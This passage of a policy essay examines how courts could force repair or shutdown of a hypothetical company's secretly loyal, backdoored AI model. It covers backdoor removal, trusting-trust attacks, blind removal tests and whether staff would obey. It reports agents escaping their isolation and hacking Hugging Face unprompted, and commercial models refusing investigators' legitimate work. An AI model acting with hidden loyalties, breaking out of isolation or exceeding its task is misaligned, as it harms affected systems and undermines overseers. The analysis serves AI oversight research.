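Their method develops an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program for adding whole numbers gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The *u* cancels out, leaving *x* + *y*. Each of the three calculations has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so the total is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which questions the program gets wrong.

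Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for some machine-learning models. Their methods use only a model's answers, so the defender doesn't need the weights. The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The correct answers must lie close to a simple, known kind of pattern, such as a straight-line relationship or a polynomial.
- The attacker can choose the model but not the correct answers or the population of cases.
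- The defender must know how the inputs are distributed. The main theorems assume that they are spread uniformly.
- The model must be accurate on most cases, which the defender can check with a sample.

Even then, the basic method for straight-line relationships can magnify small errors roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. A program that scores loan applications from a few numbers might come close to meeting these conditions, but one that answers doctors' questions about patients does not, because nobody knows how to split such a question into random questions whose answers combine into the right one. The theory shows that a backdoor can in principle be removed without first being detected, but it gives no way to repair Acme's model.

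### When the model has helped to build other things

Repairing the weights does not undo work the model has already done. If the model put a weakness into a bank's payment software, the weakness remains after the bank changes supplier. Another model may also have picked up its loyalty by training on data it wrote. Filtering that data may not prevent this, since traits can pass through data that looks harmless.

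A secretly loyal model could also pass its loyalty on to its successors, but Forethought considers such attacks potentially catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research. A simpler version of the problem could arise sooner. If Acme's current model helped build the next one, and that one helped build a third, withdrawing the current model would leave two models in service that might also be compromised. The court would need to know which model wrote which code and data, and few companies outside Acme would have reason to keep such records.

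Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns source code into machine code. Thompson described one that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords. It also put the same trick into every new version of itself that it compiled. The source code of both programs could contain no trace of the backdoor, so somebody who read every line and then recompiled everything with the same compiler would still end up with it.

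The same danger exists at Acme if engineers use the suspect model to inspect its own code, filter the training data and test its replacement. Even with honest intentions, they could then reproduce the loyalty in the new model.

### Wheeler's reply

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler found a way to test for Thompson's trick. He published the method, which he called diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. It requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second, independently developed compiler.

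1. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. This produces a new compiler, whose machine code will look different because another program generated it.
2. The tester uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. The tester compares the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler's machine code.

If the suspect compiler matches its source code, the new compiler should behave identically to it, so both should produce the same machine code from the same source. Identical output shows that the suspect compiler matches its source code, as long as the independent compiler doesn't contain the same backdoor. The test can still work if the independent compiler is slow or has other faults. But compiling has to be repeatable, and somebody still has to read the source code, because the test can't detect a backdoor written there.

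### What an independent model could do

Wheeler's approach works well for the ordinary software that Acme's model wrote. A bank could rebuild its programs from source with tools that the model never touched, and an independent model could review the source or rewrite any parts that looked suspicious. This would be slow if the bank had no repeatable way to build its software, as Britain found with Huawei's equipment.

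Wheeler's comparison does not work for the weights, because nobody can read the "source" of a model as they can read a program. The nearest equivalent is the training data and the training code. Repeating the training would usually produce different weights even at an honest company, since small differences in timing and rounding accumulate, so a mismatch would prove nothing. If Acme had made its training exactly repeatable, the experts could make such a comparison, but it would cost as much as training the model again.

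An independent model could also protect customers during the repairs. *CleanGen* (2024) describes a system in which a second, possibly weaker model replaces suspicious words in a suspect model's output. This method assumes that the same triggers have not compromised both models. The independent model could also reword each question before the suspect model receives it, which might remove a trigger that depended on an exact phrase. Rewording would not help if the loyalty responded to a subject, such as an investigation of Acme, because a good rewording keeps the subject.

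Comparing the two models' answers is less conclusive. Models without backdoors often disagree about whom to lend to or which treatment to try, so a disagreement is only a reason to look more closely. The independent model may also not be capable enough to detect a subtle flaw in code. And a model from another company isn't necessarily independent, because it may have been trained on text or code that Acme's model produced. The court should ask where the model's training data came from before relying on its answers.

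### Scattered equipment and hosted models

Removing intruders from a network can be slow even when its owners want the repair to succeed. In February 2026, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency announced that a hacking group called UNC3886 had attacked all four of the country's major telecoms operators. The operation to remove the group had lasted more than eleven months and involved over 100 people from six government agencies, working with the operators. In December 2024, months after investigators began work on the hacking group Salt Typhoon's intrusion into American phone networks, US officials said they could not be certain the hackers were out.

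In both countries, the companies wanted the intruders gone and had the passwords to their own equipment. But a telephone network has many kinds of machines in many places, operators can't simply switch them off, and an intruder who keeps one way in can use it to restore the others. If the Acme repair were similarly difficult, it could easily take a year with the company's help, and longer without it.

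A good objection to the comparison is that a hosted model is far easier to replace. Acme keeps it on a limited number of servers, so whoever controls those servers can load a clean model, and every customer's next question will go to it without anyone visiting the hospitals. Fable 5 returned less than three weeks after the June order, which shows how quickly this can happen. That repair was much simpler than removing a backdoor, since Anthropic left the underlying problem of jailbreaks to a separate screening system, but a clean model would reach customers the same way.

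The objection is right about the model itself, if a clean replacement exists and the insiders no longer control the servers. It does not apply to copies that customers run on their own machines, or to code that the model has written into thousands of programs. Both are as scattered as telephone equipment. A hospital that only asked Acme's model questions might be safe within days of switching to another model, but a bank that let the model write its payment software could need months of checking.

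### A blind removal test

The removal results above come mainly from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and there is no known published test of this kind on a frontier model. An independent organiser could run one by extending the detection contest described earlier. A repair team would apply removal methods to both the loyal and the clean copies without knowing which were which. The team would know the trigger in some trials, only the purpose of the loyalty in others, and neither in the rest. Afterwards, the people who planted the loyalties would try to activate them.

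How much a test can rule out depends on the number of attempts. Iwahana and colleagues measured success on 99 prompts. Zero successes in 99 attempts would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true success rate is below about 3 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take 299 attempts without a success. Testers would also have to vary the prompts, because a backdoor might survive in situations they hadn't tried.

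The clean copies would show how much damage the repair itself does. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight removal methods to image classifiers with a backdoor and to almost identical ones without a working backdoor. Seven of the methods also reduced the accuracy of the clean classifiers, by between 0.13 and 5.7 percentage points, and the eighth ruined them. Without clean copies, testers might think the damage came from removing the backdoor, when the same treatment would have harmed any model.

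Forethought suggests letting the defenders act last and giving them more computing power than the attackers. A court could do both once it controlled the weights. But the test should also measure effects outside the weights. Before the repair, each copy would write some software and training data, and a separate team would try to find and replace anything unsafe. After the repair, each copy would help train a small successor, which the organiser would check for the same loyalty. If a method passed every trial except the successor trial, the court could reasonably let the repaired model back into hospitals, but it should not let Acme use it to build another model.

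## Would people obey, and would the order come in time?

People have to carry out all four repairs to Acme's model. An employee of the cloud provider has to suspend an account, and an engineer has to load a clean model. The insiders need helpers too, though perhaps fewer than they would have a few years ago.

### Whose help each side needs

| Job | Side that needs it | Could AI do it in late 2026? |
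|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model's software running | Insiders | Much of it, with engineers checking the work |
| Replacing failed chips and guarding the site | Insiders | No |
| Paying suppliers and answering the court | Insiders | It could draft the documents, but banks and judges want a responsible person |
| Reporting the scheme and testifying | State | It could find suspicious records, but a person usually has to vouch for them |
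| Suspending accounts or cutting power | State | It could send the command, if a supplier's manager had authorised it |
| Analysing seized records | State | Much of it |
| Entering buildings and making arrests | State | No |

These answers are rough judgments, since no frontier developer is known to have tested how few people it could run with.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that AI can also do the work of a team of hackers. During an internal OpenAI test, some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to Perez. Insiders who wanted to break into a regulator's network might therefore not need to recruit anyone. But nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. If an executive replaced his engineers with agents like these, the agents could pursue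 goals he never set, and he would have no engineers left to stop them.

Investigators also used AI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own computers. A court's experts could meet the same refusals, so they should choose and test a model before they need it.

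The number of helpers matters because any of them can refuse or talk. Suppose each person the insiders approach has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them cooperate and keep quiet is about 73 per cent with three helpers, but only about 0.5 per cent with fifty. AI that replaced 47 of the fifty would therefore make the conspiracy far safer for the insiders, even if it did the work no better than people.

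People watch one another before deciding whom to obey. Davidson described on AXRP how coup leaders sometimes gather the senior officers, announce that everyone present has already agreed, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others are on board. Acme's chief executive could try this at a staff meeting. A court can use the same effect by telling every employee about the order at once, rather than only the legal department, so that each engineer knows the others have also heard that helping would be illegal.

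### When jail does not work

The longest American jailing for civil contempt, the kind meant to force obedience, began with a divorce. Beatty Chadwick moved $2.5 million to an account in Gibraltar and claimed it was to repay a debt. A Pennsylvania court didn't believe him, and he was jailed in 1995, to be held until he returned the money. *Are There Really “Plenty of Shapiros Out There”?* recounts how Norma Shapiro, a federal judge, ruled in his favour after nearly seven years because she doubted that more jail would change his mind. An appeals court reversed her. In 2009, after 14 years, a state court released Chadwick for much the same reason, though it still found that he could return the money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chadwick freed after 14-year contempt sentence* (2009) reported that court-ordered investigations had found none of it.

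Tommy Thompson, a treasure hunter who found a sunken steamship full of gold, spent about nine years in prison, starting at the end of 2015, for refusing to answer questions about 500 missing coins. He said they had gone to a trust in Belize and that he didn't know where they were. According to *Man hailed as a hero for finding the Ship of Gold* (Seewer, 2026), the judge ended the contempt sentence in early 2025 because he no longer thought prison would produce an answer. Thompson then served a sentence for missing a court hearing and left prison in March 2026.

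The coins were also worth about $2.5 million. Thompson may have been telling the truth, but the court in Chadwick's case found that Chadwick chose jail over giving up that much money. Executives who believe a model could bring them billions of dollars, or control of a government, have more reason to hold out.

Federal law normally lets a judge jail a witness for no more than 18 months for refusing to testify or "provide other information". The limit did not help Thompson, because his refusal broke a plea agreement. In *United States v. Apple Macpro Computer* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit applied the limit to Francis Rawls and ordered his release, with one of the three judges dissenting. Rawls had spent more than four years in custody for not decrypting hard drives that investigators had seized in a child-pornography case. He said he had forgotten the passwords, but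 the trial judge found that he remembered them. In rejecting the government's argument that Rawls wasn't a witness, the majority contrasted him with Harris, an earlier prisoner who had refused to stop sending out bogus liens and judgments against judges and prosecutors. The limit did not cover Harris, because the court wanted him to stop doing something, not to provide information.

If other courts follow the Third Circuit, an Acme engineer who refuses to reveal a key or the location of a backup can expect to leave jail after 18 months, unless prosecutors convict him of a crime. An executive who refuses to stop running the model is more like Harris and could stay in jail longer. Contempt is therefore a weaker tool for getting information, which the court may have no other way to obtain, than for halting the model, which the court could also do by cutting the power.

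These cases are a biased sample, because reporters and legal scholars write about the prisoners who hold out. Terry Childs gave up San Francisco's passwords after nine days in jail, and many other people presumably obey before a judge jails them. There seems to be no reliable count of how often jail makes people obey or how long it takes.

### Apple's App Store

A company can also disobey an order while claiming to comply with it. In 2021 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment options outside its App Store. Apple allowed this but charged a 27 per cent commission on those purchases. Epic Games, the developer that had sued Apple, asked her to enforce the order, and on 30 April 2025 she found Apple in contempt.

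Her ruling, which 9to5Mac quotes, shows how Apple decided whether to obey, something outsiders rarely see. Phil Schiller, a senior executive, had argued for compliance, but the chief executive, Tim Cook, sided with the finance team. The judge found that Alex Roman, a vice-president of finance, had lied under oath, and Apple's internal documents contradicted the company's testimony. She also referred the matter to federal prosecutors for possible criminal contempt, as an appendix that Apple (2026) filed with the Supreme Court shows.

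Apple kept litigating. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but told the judge to reconsider what commission Apple could charge (Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025)). The court refused a rehearing in March 2026, with no judge calling for a vote (IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026)). On 6 May Justice Elena Kagan declined to pause the ruling, which sent Apple back to Gonzalez Rogers to argue about the commission (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *9th U.S. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld contempt ruling* (2026)). The Supreme Court then agreed to hear the dispute over the injunction's "spirit".

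Apple never announced that it would defy the court, and it had a business to protect, so its conduct is little evidence of how people prepared to risk prison would act. But it does show that a senior ally of the court inside the company may not be enough. Schiller could only advise, because Cook made the decision about commissions. A junior engineer at Acme with an administrator's account could do more for the judge than Schiller did, because he could end the model's jobs himself before anyone overruled him.

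### Uber's Montreal office

When investigators from Revenu Québec, the province's tax agency, searched Uber's Montreal office under a warrant in May 2015, Uber's employees sided with the company. Staff at headquarters in San Francisco remotely logged off every computer in the office, and the investigators left without any evidence, according to a Bloomberg report that appears in Stanford Law School's *Uber’s Secret Tool for Keeping the Cops in the Dark*. Uber later confirmed that it had been able to lock devices remotely during raids outside the United States, and said it had stopped using the tool. Uber reportedly also used it in places including Paris, Hong Kong, Brussels and Amsterdam, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Uber used secret technology to hinder investigations in Montreal and other cities*.

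Uber challenged the Montreal warrants in court, which went badly for it. In May 2016 Judge Guy Cournoyer of Quebec's Superior Court upheld them, and wrote that the company's conduct "had all the characteristics of an attempt to obstruct", as quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Uber Reportedly Erased Evidence Before Revenu Quebec’s Raid on Montreal Offices* (2016). Samuel Spangenberg, who had been a forensic investigator at Uber, alleged that the company had also erased the computers' data and that he had helped. Nobody else is known to have confirmed the erasure. The tax agency seems to have obtained some of Uber's data despite the lockout, because iPhone in Canada's *Supreme Court Rejects Uber’s Appeal of Revenu Quebec Financial Data Seizure* (2017) reported that Cournoyer had found its seizure justified. (The headline names the wrong court.)

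The lockout kept the records from investigators on the day they came, though it didn't win Uber's case. The staff who did it were in another country and following a company routine, so none of them had to defy an officer face to face. They may not have thought it was illegal. Albert Gidari, a privacy specialist at Stanford Law School, called the boundary of obstruction "a fine line". Acme's insiders could give such a routine to an AI system, which would carry it out if it had been trained to obey them. Marshals should therefore have the network company cut the site's outside connections before they announce themselves.

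Spangenberg's account also suggests that an employee who turns against his company is likely to do so well after a raid. He said he had helped the company on the day of the raid, and his allegations became public about a year and a half later. Such a witness is very useful at a trial but comes too late to help officers who are locked out of computers during the raid.

### Employees who object

Staff at AI companies often criticise their industry's conduct. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of frontier developers signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Perez reports.

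Their signatures are weak evidence that they would defy an executive. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, so many of the signatories were agreeing with their bosses. Signing was legal and quick, and more than a thousand colleagues did it too. The signatories asked for a new international arrangement but did not commit to stop work. An Acme engineer who shut down the model against a direct instruction would risk his job and might be acting alone.

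Actions that require an employee to give something up are more informative. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result (OpenAI later said that it would not take them). But an objector who resigns can no longer switch off the company's machines, so he would be more useful to the court if he stayed and kept his access.

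The biggest staff revolt at a frontier developer was in support of its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its staff. A receiver who dismissed Acme's executives might face a similar revolt, especially if employees thought their shares would become worthless. But OpenAI's employees were not defying a court, and no judge had found that Altman had deceived his customers. Many of them might behave differently if they could go to jail for helping their boss.

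### What the Hugging Face attack shows about time

Even if everyone obeys, the order may come too late. Somebody has to become suspicious, work out who is responsible and gather evidence before a judge can issue it. Others then have to carry it out and check the result. Dates for most of these steps are available from the Hugging Face attack, mainly in OpenAI's technical report on it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
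|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to a test and advise that they need not stop it. |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19 July | Another internal alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment. |
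| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the model family and locked its weights. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version of the model. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish their reports. |

A court order needs a defendant, and Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began. It ended the attack without knowing, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI only after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and the two compared what they knew.

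In late May, an internal OpenAI team had already noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents in early July did not recognize the significance of those messages. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Nobody there is known to have hidden anything, whereas Acme's insiders would have strong reason to keep an alert from spreading.

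OpenAI took longer to check that the halt had worked than to order it. It had full access to its own systems and wanted the models off, yet it did not find the last known version until nine days after it had identified the cause. That is probably the best available evidence on how long a cooperative developer needs to find every running copy of a model, and a court facing defiant insiders should expect to need longer.

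The outside reviewers published 37 days after OpenAI made the link. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the earlier warnings and the later containment. An examiner at Acme would need the right to choose which dates to investigate.

### How quickly officials can act

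The government moved much faster against Fable 5 in June, when customers lost access about a day after Amazon's warning. Officials already knew whose model it was, so they didn't have to identify a culprit. They also acted on disputed evidence. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's research report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. A judge would normally examine the evidence more carefully before shutting down a company's main product.

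Courts can be quick when the facts are clear. If government lawyers had a sworn statement from Acme's informant and a finished draft, a judge could sign a temporary restraining order the same day. But the pace can vary widely even within one case, as it did in the Apple dispute. In August 2020 Gonzalez Rogers granted part of an emergency order a week after Epic asked for it. In March 2024 Epic asked her to enforce the later injunction, and she took more than 13 months to find Apple in contempt. The court had still not ruled on Florida's request to restrict OpenAI's development more than a month after the state filed it.

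None of this is fast enough once the insiders know an order is coming. In the earlier example, copying the weights took 27 minutes, which is less time than a judge would need to read the application. Shortening the court's work from a week to a day would protect the hospitals sooner, but it wouldn't stop the insiders from copying the weights. Keeping the application secret until officials are ready to act would do more to prevent that.

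### Who gains from delay

Before the insiders learn of the investigation, delay mostly helps the state. Investigators can find the backups, prepare every supplier to act at the same moment, and arrange another model for the hospitals. German police investigated CyberBunker for about five years before raiding it. But in the meantime, Acme's customers keep relying on a disloyal model, and the company may be using it to build a successor. Each extra week also gives the insiders another chance to hear about the case.

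The insiders gain far more than the government does from the hours after they find out about the order. They can copy the weights, alter records and tell their staff that the order is a mistake.

If the government gets through those hours with the service offline, delay starts to hurt Acme again. The company has to pay its suppliers without income from the model, while competitors release better models and employees look for other jobs. This holds only if the model stays off during the appeals. A judge who let it run until the appeals ended would give the insiders months or years of normal business, which is why Kagan's refusal to pause the Apple ruling mattered to Epic. Delay could also help Acme if it were close to automating its own research, because a company that could secretly build a much more capable system within six months would gain more from waiting than the government would.

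### Testing obedience and speed

Courts could settle part of the dispute about contempt by using their own files to count how many people obeyed after a judge jailed them, and how soon. Researchers should count refusals to reveal information separately from refusals to stop an act, since the 18-month limit may not apply to both in the same way.

Predicting what AI company staff would do is harder. The shutdown drill described earlier excluded the developer's employees, but a companion exercise could test them. An independent organiser would give engineers at a frontier developer a realistic court order and then a conflicting instruction from an executive. Observers would record which one each engineer obeyed, and whether engineers answered differently in private than in front of colleagues. Employees who knew it was an exercise might be more willing to obey the court than they would be in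 a real dispute, so the results would probably overstate compliance.

A separate exercise could start with a planted warning, such as an engineer's report of a backdoor, and time each step until outsiders confirm that the model is off. The organiser should run it once with the executives helping and once with them playing insiders who resist the order. The difference between the two times would be the first measurement of how much defiance slows enforcement.

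Even if thirty engineers took part and none followed the executive, the organiser could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 10 per cent of such engineers would. In a company with a thousand engineers, nearly a hundred could still be willing to help, and the insiders might need only two or three.
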